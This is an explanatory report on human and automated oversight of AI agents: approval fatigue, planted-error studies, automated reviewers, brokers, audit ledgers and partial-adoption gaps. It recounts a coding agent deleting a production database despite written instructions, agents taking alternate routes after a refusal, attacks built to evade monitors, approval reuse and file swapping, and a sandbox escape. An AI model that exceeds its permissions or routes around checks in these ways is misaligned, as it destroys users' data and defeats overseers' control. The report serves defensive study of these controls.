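The preprint's only author, Alfredo Metere, works for Enclawed, the vendor whose software provides the reference implementation. In 27,000 simulated runs, the test flagged every run with a planted fault and none of the clean ones. The planted faults were the four kinds that the definition is meant to exclude, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

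Metere acknowledges that two different payloads to the same target can both pass. In the preprint's example, a person approves one line for a log file, and the agent writes a different line to the same file. For the mailing, the result depends on what counts as the target. If the target is the mail account, a mailing with a 121st customer added would still pass. If each recipient is a separate target, the extra customer would fail the test, but a rewritten notice to the original 120 would still pass.

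Adding the content digest to the comparison would close most of this gap, provided the auditor can find out what was sent or deployed. For a deployment, the auditor could compute the digest of the running build. For an email, the company would need the provider's copy of each message, and should check before the first mailing whether the provider keeps one.

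## How well people review approval requests

An approval can match the right digest, come from the right person and arrive on time, yet still let through an email that should never go out. m.osei may not have read the request, perhaps because it was the fortieth that day. m.osei may have read it without understanding it, which is easy when an agent asks to run `python3 setup.py` and only the script shows what the command will do. Or m.osei may have understood it but lacked the knowledge or authority to refuse. Someone in customer support can read all 120 names without knowing who lost service on Tuesday, and a junior engineer may not feel able to block a release that the head of the department is waiting for.

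Each failure needs a different remedy. Sending fewer requests may help a reviewer who has stopped reading them, but not one who can't interpret a shell command. A clearer approval screen doesn't help a junior engineer who lacks the authority to reject requests.

### How often people say yes

Most of the published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accept 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject plans much more often, 39% of the time.

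Many users also stop the prompts from appearing. In an earlier Anthropic study that The Decoder describes, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Some of the rise in automatic approval may have simpler causes, since people who dislike the default will eventually change it, and people who distrust the agent may never reach 750 sessions.

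By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered `python` or `node`, which can run any program, so the rules approved almost everything.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links these habits to damage. Of 290 reports of agents damaging files, 105 involved problems with user review. In 80 of those, the user had approved all actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for the user to judge the action, with some reports falling into both groups. The `setup.py` request is one of the paper's examples.

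Measuring how carefully people review requests requires knowing which requests were bad. Anthropic suggests that an acceptance rate of 97% means many users click through by reflex, which may be true, but the rate alone can't show it. If one request in 200 is bad, a perfect reviewer accepts 99.5% of requests, and a user who accepts 97% refuses at least five good requests for every bad one. The 39% figure for plans doesn't show how careful reviewers are either, because people often reject a plan when they just want the work done differently.

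### Studies with planted errors

Researchers can measure how well people review approval requests by planting bad ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases, in which some of its actions went beyond what the user had requested.

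Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues asked unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which were malicious (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the supplied checks (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026).

| Study | Reviewers | Planted errors | Caught | Time |
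|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 dangerous command per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Yan, with approval of every action | 34 people | 7 of 18 actions | 60% | About 8 seconds per request |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 45–76%, depending on the screen | 16–39 seconds per request |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | A hidden defect in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% | 10.8 minutes per task when caught, 5.8 when missed |

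The rates aren't directly comparable, because the errors differed in difficulty. Even within the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another.

Anthropic's result is the most alarming, but the company was testing its own alternative to manual approval. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so a developer guarding a real production database would probably do better. The drop within sessions is harder to dismiss, with testers refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop may be because testers who approve requests quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

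Some of the decisions that Yan's study counted as errors were debatable. When the assistant requested approval to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of the participants who reviewed every action allowed it. The task didn't include a call, but many travellers would welcome one. Only 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling. The participants were judging actions taken on behalf of a user, and may have approved what they would have liked for themselves. A company's reviewer instead has to judge whether someone else's instruction covers the action.

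### Where checking breaks down

Dissanayake and colleagues followed what the programmers did in each of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect:

| How far the programmer got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. Very few programmers did nothing. The most common reason they missed a defect was that their checks couldn't have found it. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, programmers produced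 evidence of the defect but didn't understand what it meant.

The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a defect, as they rated it four or five out of five after 34 of the 43 misses. Skill was a better guide. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers who struggle to review an agent's code treat test results as guarantees that it is correct. In the deployment job, a team lead may likewise see "all tests passed" and accept the release. If the agent also wrote the tests, the tests may omit the case that the code gets wrong.

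A broker can record how long an approver had a request open. Accepting 120 recipients after three seconds is good evidence that the approver didn't read the list. A long delay is much weaker evidence that they did, since they may have been doing something else while the request was open.

### Five bad requests in a thousand

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 requests a week, of which five are bad. The reviewer catches 40% of the bad requests and wrongly refuses 2% of the good ones. The company then lets 950 low-risk requests through automatically, which leaves 50 for the reviewer, including all five bad ones. These figures are illustrative, and the results are averages:

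| | 5 bad in 1,000 | 5 bad in 50, same detection rate | 5 bad in 50, higher detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Bad requests that pass | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Good requests refused | 19.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 9% | 69% | 80% |

If the detection rate stays the same, three bad requests get through whether or not the 950 requests are removed. But with the full queue, about nine refusals in ten are mistakes, and each mistake holds up a colleague's work, so the reviewer will probably start to accept doubtful requests. This is a form of alert fatigue, in which people who mostly get false or unimportant warnings stop responding to the real ones.

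The shorter queue also leaves time for proper review. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw an action's full history took a median of 39 seconds to decide. At that speed, 1,000 requests would take nearly 11 hours, while 50 would take about half an hour.

The company might also remove bad requests from review by mistake. If one of the five bad requests is among the 950, it passes, and so do 30% of the other four on average, for a total of 2.2. If two are among the 950, the total is 2.9, and almost all of the benefit is gone.

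### Fewer requests

Whether people review a shorter queue more carefully is uncertain. The decline within Anthropic's sessions suggests that they would, but Yan found no sign of it. In one version of that study, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and left the other 10 to participants, including all seven that went beyond the original request. Compared with when they reviewed all 18, participants spent about 12 seconds on each action rather than 8, but approved 46% of the excessive actions rather than 40%.

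However, bad requests were common in Yan's study. They made up 39% of the full queue and 70% of the short one, so participants had plenty of reason to be suspicious in both. None of these studies tested a queue in which only one request in 200 was bad, which is closer to what a company would face.

Yan also let some participants write their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than requiring approval for every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed those decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the rules sent back to them. It isn't clear why they were so lenient. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment had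 ended, which weakens the comparison.

### More exact screens

Hossain and colleagues provide the best evidence on what to display. In their main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine on its own. Each group of 20 volunteers saw requests of this sort in a different form:

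| What the volunteers saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers did better with exact arguments than with a description, and better still with the history log. The gain from the final statement is less certain, since the plausible range after adjustment ran from 20 points better than the log to 4 points worse. The statement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where each group approved 7 of 30.

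A good summary can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display for a web-browsing agent that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it but were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier test, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

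*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that agents were better at avoiding manipulative web pages when people watched them work, but that supervising the agents narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

None of these studies tested a screen that shows only the difference between two intents, such as "1 customer added, text unchanged". This design seems sensible, given how much it helped reviewers to see the exact arguments, but a reviewer who sees only the changes could miss a mistake that was already in the first version.

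### Planted tests and second reviewers

A company could occasionally plant a bad request in the queue to keep reviewers alert. After programmers in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. One programmer said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement.

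The effect of a visible failure may also fade quickly. When a hidden defect came right after a task the agent had obviously failed, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a planted test once a quarter would do little to keep reviewers alert.

Planted tests are more clearly useful for measurement, because a company that doesn't know its reviewers' detection rate can't apply the rule for when review is worthwhile. Anthropic's method was safe because it changed only the text on the screen, so the dangerous command never ran even if the reviewer approved it. A broker would need similar protection, and the ledger should mark each planted request as a test so that an auditor doesn't mistake it for a real attack.

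A second reviewer adds less when both people read the same screen, know the same things or assume that the other has checked. Anthropic's figures hint at how much this matters, though they compare people with a model. The company's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed, so adding their refusals to the model's would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

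A second reviewer with different knowledge would probably add more. For the outage notice, someone from the network team could check who lost service while m.osei checks the wording. For the deployment, a database engineer could review the migration. No study cited here tests this arrangement.

### Automated reviewers

Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, became the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. According to Anthropic, it works like this:

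1. Fixed rules approve actions such as reading files and editing inside the project.
2. For everything else, a model gives a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again with step-by-step reasoning.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

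The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could influence its decision, or web pages and other tool output, where an attacker could hide instructions. By default, its rules block production deployments, so the release in the deployment job wouldn't run without a clear instruction from the user.

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked just 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

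Automated review introduces its own errors. Auto mode usually recognises that an action is dangerous but misjudges whether the user has agreed to it. For example, it may treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a shared code history. Anthropic hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A typed intent with its own approval avoids this problem because the broker compares two digests instead of interpreting a remark.

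An automated reviewer can also block many commands and still miss the harmful ones. In one set of file-handling tasks in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a reviewer called TS-Guard blocked 39% of all commands but stopped the harmful command in only 9% of the dangerous tasks. It wrongly blocked the harmless versions of those tasks at the same rate.

Attackers can also look for weak points in automated checks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. It detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but the rate fell to 75% when the attacks were designed to evade it and to 64% when some activity records were missing.

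Their monitor can also return "unknown". Blocking every unknown case is safe, but when records were incomplete, it left agents able to finish only 77% of their legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a person along with a statement of what evidence is missing. That would use human review where the software can't decide, provided the reviewers can find the missing facts.

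This division of labour risks automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's judgement in place of one's own. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Those with a usually reliable computer aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while those without the aid missed only 3%. A reviewer who sees only the requests that the software passes on can't notice problems in the rest, so someone should also audit a sample of those the software approved. In Yan's results, by contrast, the model passed every excessive action on to people, who approved nearly half of them.

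Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That seems right for the deployment, with automated review running first and able to refuse a release but not approve one.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of what the article explicitly calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The requirement follows the same delayed timetable as Article 12.

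Warning people that checks are limited may not achieve much by itself. Dissanayake and colleagues told their programmers at the start that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality, but the programmers still failed to fix 61% of the hidden defects.

The Act does more about the third kind of failure, where a reviewer can't refuse. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires two such people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. But the Act sets no minimum detection rate for these reviewers and doesn't require anyone to measure their actual rate.

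## How partial adoption fails

A reviewer can refuse only the requests that reach them. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, without asking anyone. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production database and its backups.

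Railway already had a safeguard for this kind of mistake. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that customers who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Deletions through Railway's API, the interface for other programs, took effect at once, and customers could not undo them. On the user's machine, the agent found an API token that gave access to the whole account. The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

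Partial adoption means using typed intents, approval gates or logging for some effects or stages but not others. The PocketOS deletion involved three comparable gaps: a second route to the same effect, a credential the agent could access, and a rule that existed only as text. Two other gaps are harder to notice. An approval may not cover what actually runs, and the ledger may record only what the broker did.

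### A second route to the same effect

Railway had put a 48-hour delay on deletions made through its dashboard, but not on those made through its API. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the delay now covers API deletions too. This is a good fix because it applies whichever route a request takes. However, somebody must still notice the deletion within 48 hours, and the delay doesn't restrict the many actions besides deleting volumes that an account-wide token allows.

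Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which gives agents a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent using it can't go rogue. That can only be true if the agent has no other access to Railway. If the old token is still on the disk, the agent can also call the unrestricted API.

The same thing can easily happen with the two example jobs. A company may route its customer mailings through a broker and forget that its support desk, newsletter tool and calendar also send email. It may deploy through the broker, while a merge, a scheduled pipeline or the hosting company's website can also start a deployment. The company's policy then applies only when the agent uses the broker, and the other routes have no check. An agent can end up on one of those routes without bad intentions, because agents routinely try another method when one fails, and a refusal from the broker looks like a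 failure.

Yu (2026) argues in *Metis*, a single-author preprint about software for running agents, that a gate should therefore report which paths it covers. In Metis, built-in tools, plugins and MCP tools all go through one list and one permission gate, whether or not a person is watching. Yu checked the gate's decisions in ten cases across five routes, and all ten were as expected. In another test, an agent started a second agent with narrower permissions. The gate and a filtered list of tools together blocked an unauthorised effect and hid all five tools that could have bypassed the restriction. With both protections off, the effect occurred and the tools were visible.

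These tests are small and cover a few declared cases. Yu's description of the gate's limits is probably more useful to other developers than the results. For example, the component that controls the mouse and keyboard runs outside the main program and has its own check, and the gate relies on each tool to declare its permission needs correctly. Like McCann's theorems, the formal results in *Agenra* hold only if every relevant message, write and delegation passes through a point that the system models.

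### Credentials within the agent's reach

A broker needs its own key to the mail account, so a company that installs a broker will probably create one. The old key often stays in its original file because some nightly report still uses it. Until somebody revokes the old key, any agent that can read that file can send email without going through the broker or getting human approval.

Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace, a single project or one environment within a project. The PocketOS token had the broadest scope. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. A token for the staging environment couldn't have deleted the production volume. But narrow tokens don't replace a broker, because an agent with a production token could still delete that volume.

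A leftover credential also makes the records harder to interpret. Railway's API treated the agent's request the same as one from an engineer's command line or an automated pipeline. If an agent uses a person's token, the provider's log may show the deletion as that person's action.

It seems better to start looking for such credentials in the mail provider's list of active keys than in the agent's configuration, because the provider's list shows every way the agent could send email and the configuration shows only the ways the company intended.

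### Rules that exist only as text

Many developers put security rules for coding agents in an instruction file, such as the `CLAUDE.md` file that Claude Code reads. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* states that 84–96% of the security rules in such files lacked a matching control in the surrounding software. That figure comes from Yan (2026), *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, which makes a narrower claim.

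Yan collected 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files and extracted 4,661 sentences or lines containing words such as "never" or "must". A language model classed 870 of them as security rules and looked for a built-in Claude Code control that could apply each one without extra code. Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180. The answer depended on how completely a control had to cover the rule:

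| Standard | Rules with a matching control | Rules without one |
|---|---|---|
| The model's labels for all 870 rules | 16.6% | 83.4% |
| One person's looser reading of the sample | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| Both people's agreed strict reading of the sample | 4.4% | 95.6% |

The rule "Do not run rails credentials" has a matching control, because a developer can configure Claude Code to deny that exact command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none, because the built-in controls match commands and file paths and can't inspect a commit's contents. For a rule such as "run npm publish only when cutting a release", a control could block the command, but it would also block it during a release, so the rule has a match only under the looser reading.

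Yan checked whether a suitable control existed for each rule, not whether anything enforced the rule. Something else may have enforced some of the unmatched rules, such as a scanner that rejects commits containing passwords, and developers may never have switched on some of the matching controls. The share of unenforced rules could therefore be higher or lower than 84–96%.

The sample also makes the figure less reliable. Yan's extraction method found about two-thirds of the security rules in a set of files that a person read in full, and 58% of the repositories had no stars on GitHub, so few were well-known projects. In a second collection of files, the model matched 25.1% of rules to a built-in control, which would leave about 75% without one. We can safely say that most written security rules in these files had no matching built-in control, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

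Only 6.9% of rules about authorisation and approval had a match, compared with 31.5% of rules about destructive commands. This split is tentative because the model and the human labeller often disagreed about a rule's category. It does fit the rest of the evidence, since a file-path pattern can't record whether a manager approved something.

Developers get no warning about any of this. A rule's wording didn't show whether a control supported it either, since rules with "never" and "do not" had matching controls at similar rates. Yan suggests that the software show next to each rule whether a control supports it. A company with a broker could do this manually by making each line in the agent's instructions either cite a rule in the broker's policy or carry the label "advisory".

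### Approvals that don't cover what runs

A team can require approval for every deployment and still approve something different from what the deployment does. *Shall We Approve?* describes two cases in which Claude Code's auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One command ran a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment, and the other ran a database migration that also deleted three tables.

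CAPER, the preprint's system, first runs a command in a sandbox and gives the approver a short report of the changes. For the migration, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and CAPER blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw trace, and the median approval took 3.2 seconds. Running commands in a sandbox first suits files and databases better than email.

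The record looks complete to an auditor because the ledger contains a named approver, a valid digest and a successful deployment. These entries are accurate for the command, but nobody agreed to lose three tables. Tying an approval to the bytes of a command is therefore not enough if the command can do things the approver had no way of seeing.

### What a clean ledger shows about 1,000 effects

Suppose a company's agents caused 1,000 external effects in October, counting each email and each change to a cloud service as one effect. Of these, 900 went through the broker, and its ledger shows no violations.

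An auditor can conclude that the 900 complied with the rules that were in the policy and can be checked from the ledger. That result is partly built in, because the broker refuses anything that breaks a rule. The ledger gives no information about the other 100. Any number of them could have broken a rule, so the violation rate for October is between 0% and 10%.

The auditor did not draw the 900 at random, so they can't be treated as a very large sample of the 1,000. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US auditing standard, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in a class to evaluate some characteristic of the class. If the auditor had drawn 900 of the 1,000 at random and found no violations, the remaining 100 would very likely be fine. If even two of the 1,000 had been violations, a random sample of that size would miss both only about 1% of the time.

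But the 900 aren't a random sample, because they include only the effects that went through a check. Some of the 100 that didn't may come from a script that predates the broker, and some from an agent that tried another method after a refusal. Any violations in October would probably be among those 100.

The ledger doesn't even reveal that the 100 exist. It has 900 receipts for 900 brokered effects and looks complete. To discover the rest, the auditor has to compare it with records that the broker didn't write:

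1. The auditor obtains the mail provider's log of sent messages and the cloud provider's log of changes, covering every key and account that belongs to the company. The exports should come directly from the providers, so that nobody at the company can trim them.
2. A program matches each entry with a receipt, using the identifier that the provider returned at the time.
3. The auditor investigates whatever is left on either side.

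| | Mail provider | Cloud provider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects in the provider's log | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Effects with a matching receipt | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Effects with no receipt | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The next step is to sort the 100 by credential. Suppose 64 of the emails used the key of an old newsletter script, and the other six used a key in a developer's configuration file. Of the cloud changes, 28 came from a release pipeline, and two were deletions under an engineer's personal token. The company can move the script and the pipeline behind the broker within a week or so. It has to ask the engineer about the two deletions, since the log can't show whether the engineer or an agent used the token.

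An auditor can find an effect more easily than judge whether it was allowed. A provider's log may contain an email's recipient and time but not its text, and it won't contain the company's approval. The company can avoid part of this problem with a rule that all customer email must go through the broker. Each of the 70 emails then breaks the rule regardless of its content, and the auditor doesn't have to reconstruct an approval that may never have existed.

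The auditor also has to count the same unit in the ledger and the provider's log, because a mailing to 120 customers is one intent in the ledger but up to 120 messages in the log.

This comparison can't find effects at a provider that nobody asked for records. If an agent opened an account with another mail service, its messages would be missing from both records, though the company's log of outgoing network connections might show the traffic. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* acknowledges the same gap in its design. It also cites a study that replayed existing agent logs and found that they rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, which would make matching much harder.

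### Jing's eight configurations

The most detailed measurements of partial protection come from Jing, whose September 2026 preprint compares eight versions of one system, from no protection to everything switched on. The benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 normal tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations
- 122 dangerous operations in disguise
- 31 attacks on the approval process
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file

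Five of the disguised operations could never have run, so attack success is the share of the other 117 that a configuration permitted. The main results cover six configurations:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% (115 of 117) | 0% |
| Rules that examine the command's text | 43.6% (51 of 117) | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% (36 of 117) | 0% |
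| Full architecture, with a check of file contents before execution | 30.8% (36 of 117) | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% (9 of 117) | 11.1% (6 of 54) |
| Structured intents only | 22.2% (4 of 18) | 0% |

Simple rules on the command's text stopped 64 attacks. The full architecture, which adds structured intents, auditing and stricter handling of failures, stopped 15 more. The sandbox, which restricts what a program can change regardless of which command started it, then stopped 27 of the remaining 36, about a quarter of the total improvement. Jing reports the sandbox's contribution separately so that it isn't attributed to the architecture.

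The 30.8% is a result for partial adoption. The full architecture accepts structured intents but still accepts arbitrary shell commands, and most of the attacks came as shell commands. The figure therefore can't show how well a system would do if it accepted only intents.

Only the last row tests that, and it covers just 18 attacks, because the other 99 were available only as command text, which an intent-only system can't receive. Four of the 18 succeeded, or 22.2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9.0% to 45.2%, so the true rate could be close to that of the sandboxed system or as bad as that of the simple text rules. The 18 attacks may also have been easier or harder than the other 99. For both reasons, the 22.2% can't be ranked above or below the other rows. A real attacker facing such a system would write malicious intents instead of shell commands, so it would be misleading to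 count the 99 as blocked and report a rate of 3.4% (4 out of 117).

Jing deliberately used pessimistic scoring, counting any action the system escalated for approval as executed because an agent might approve its own request. A good reviewer would have improved the results. Under the same scoring, even the sandboxed configuration had a false-allow rate of 23.0% for openly dangerous operations, which is consistent with 17 of the 74 being allowed. This is worse than the 7.7% figure, even though these attacks were undisguised.

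#### The cost in refused work

The sandboxed system at first appeared to refuse 11 of the 54 normal tasks, or 20.4%. Jing reviewed them and found that five only read data, which the real sandbox would allow. The other six were genuine refusals, so the corrected refusal rate is 11.1%.

All six refusals of normal tasks came from the sandbox, which had closed a temporary folder where the policy gate permitted changes. The broker would therefore approve an action that then failed for no visible reason. Teams that add controls one at a time are likely to run into this mismatch, and some will switch the sandbox off. Jing recommends giving both controls the same boundaries.

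#### Prompts as the only protection

Jing also tested the easiest form of partial adoption, an instruction to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

These percentages overstate how often the models disobeyed, because Jing again counted a request for approval as execution, although a model that stopped to ask had done what the prompt required. Under this scoring, GPT-6 Astra permitted every disguised attack. Across all its calls, it chose to execute 67.3% of the time, asked for approval 32.7% of the time, and never refused. The comparison with the gate is still reasonable because Jing scored both the same way, but the models were tested on a smaller sample of cases.

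Inconsistent answers are more damaging for prompt-only rules. At the setting that should make a model's answers most repeatable, all five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7–71.3% of the time. A company could test its instruction, see the agent ask for approval, and later find that it went ahead without asking in the same situation.

#### Four defects

The tests exposed four defects in Jing's own system that design review had missed, two of which concerned approvals. In an early version, the approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could replace the file after somebody approved the action. In an end-to-end test, two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. After Jing added a check of the file's contents, none of the seven ran. With this check, the system blocked 90.3% of the benchmark's attacks on approvals, up from 61.3%. The check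 had no effect on the disguised operations, so two rows of the table are identical.

A later version sometimes let an agent reuse an approval. It blocked 77.8% of attempts to do so, and blocked all of them after Jing made each approval valid for a single use. The defect had not been visible in the logs, because a reused approval looked like an ordinary permitted action.

Another defect made the system seem safer than it was. A programming error caused two kinds of intent to fail every time, and the system recorded each failure as a refusal, which inflated its refusal rate.

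The fourth defect affected the ledger. When several processes wrote to it at once, some entries disappeared without an error:

| Simultaneous writers | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The main benchmark did not reveal this because it had run one action at a time and recorded everything. Jing fixed the problem by making each process wait its turn and forcing every entry onto the disk, which made each write take about 4.5 times as long. The program that read the ledger also skipped damaged lines without reporting them.

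In the October audit's comparison with the providers' logs, a brokered effect whose entry had been lost would look the same as an effect that had bypassed the broker. Without that comparison, nobody would know the entry was missing.

#### How far the results carry

Jing, an independent researcher, designed the system and wrote the benchmark, and all the tests ran on a single Windows computer. The 7.7% for the sandboxed system comes largely from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing partly checked this by running 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect.

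The close agreement between 7.7% and 7.6% is mostly luck. Five of the 94 attacks succeeded, and the model also predicted five successes, but none of the predicted attacks was among them. One success was a clear escape, in which a command deleted a file outside the permitted area. The model relied on the false assumption that a sandbox that blocks writes to a location also blocks deletions there.

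The evidence for the sandbox itself is stronger. Jing ran 88 of the attacks with the real sandbox on and then off. Turning it off let through 45 commands that it had stopped, and no command changed in the other direction. In the first attempt, two commands reached Jing's live system through a route that the setup had left open, and they deleted a protected file. An automatic check detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file.

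### Real protection and false confidence

The case for partial measures is that they work on the actions they cover. Rules on command text are crude, yet they stopped more than half of Jing's attacks without refusing any normal tasks. If Railway's 48-hour window had covered the API, the PocketOS deletion would have been trivial to reverse. A company that waited until it could mediate every effect would have no protection in the meantime.

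The case against partial controls is that they may give people false confidence. A reviewer who approves mailings all day may assume that no other mailings exist. A manager who reads "no violations in October" will probably not ask how many effects the statement covers. A developer who has written "never delete production data" may feel that the matter is settled. Such false confidence seems likely, since automation bias works in much the same way. But neither Yan nor Jing measured anyone's beliefs, so the size of the problem is unknown, whereas Jing did measure the attacks that partial controls stopped.

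The protection that partial coverage gives also depends on the cause of the harm. If mistakes happen at random, a broker that handles 90% of effects can catch at most 90% of the mistakes. If an attacker is steering the agent, the same coverage may give very little protection, because the attacker needs only one open route. The same applies to an agent that keeps trying until something works. No one has reported that the PocketOS agent was under attack, but it still found the one interface without an undo.

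On balance, partial measures are worth having if the company reports their coverage along with their results. Instead of "no violations", it could report "no violations among 900 brokered effects, and 100 effects outside the broker", which would lead most readers to ask about the 100.

### One control everywhere, or one kind of effect completely

A company that can't do everything at once has two sensible ways to begin. It can apply one control to all of its agents' effects, or it can cover one class of effect from end to end:

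| | One control across all effects | One class of effect, fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Every agent runs in a sandbox | All customer email goes through the broker |
| Errors it can catch | Actions by routes that nobody listed | Wrong recipients, altered text, missing approvals |
| Errors it can miss | Harmful actions that look normal to the operating system | Anything in another class, such as a deletion |
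| What an auditor can confirm | The control was active | The ledger and the provider's log match |

*Kairos* and *AgentBouncer* take the broad approach. Kairos surrounds the agent with an isolation layer that the agent cannot bypass, so its coverage doesn't depend on which tool the agent uses. It can apply a file change to a copy that only the agent sees, and hold the real change until it has decided whether to allow it. AgentBouncer converts network requests to the same format as system calls and checks both.

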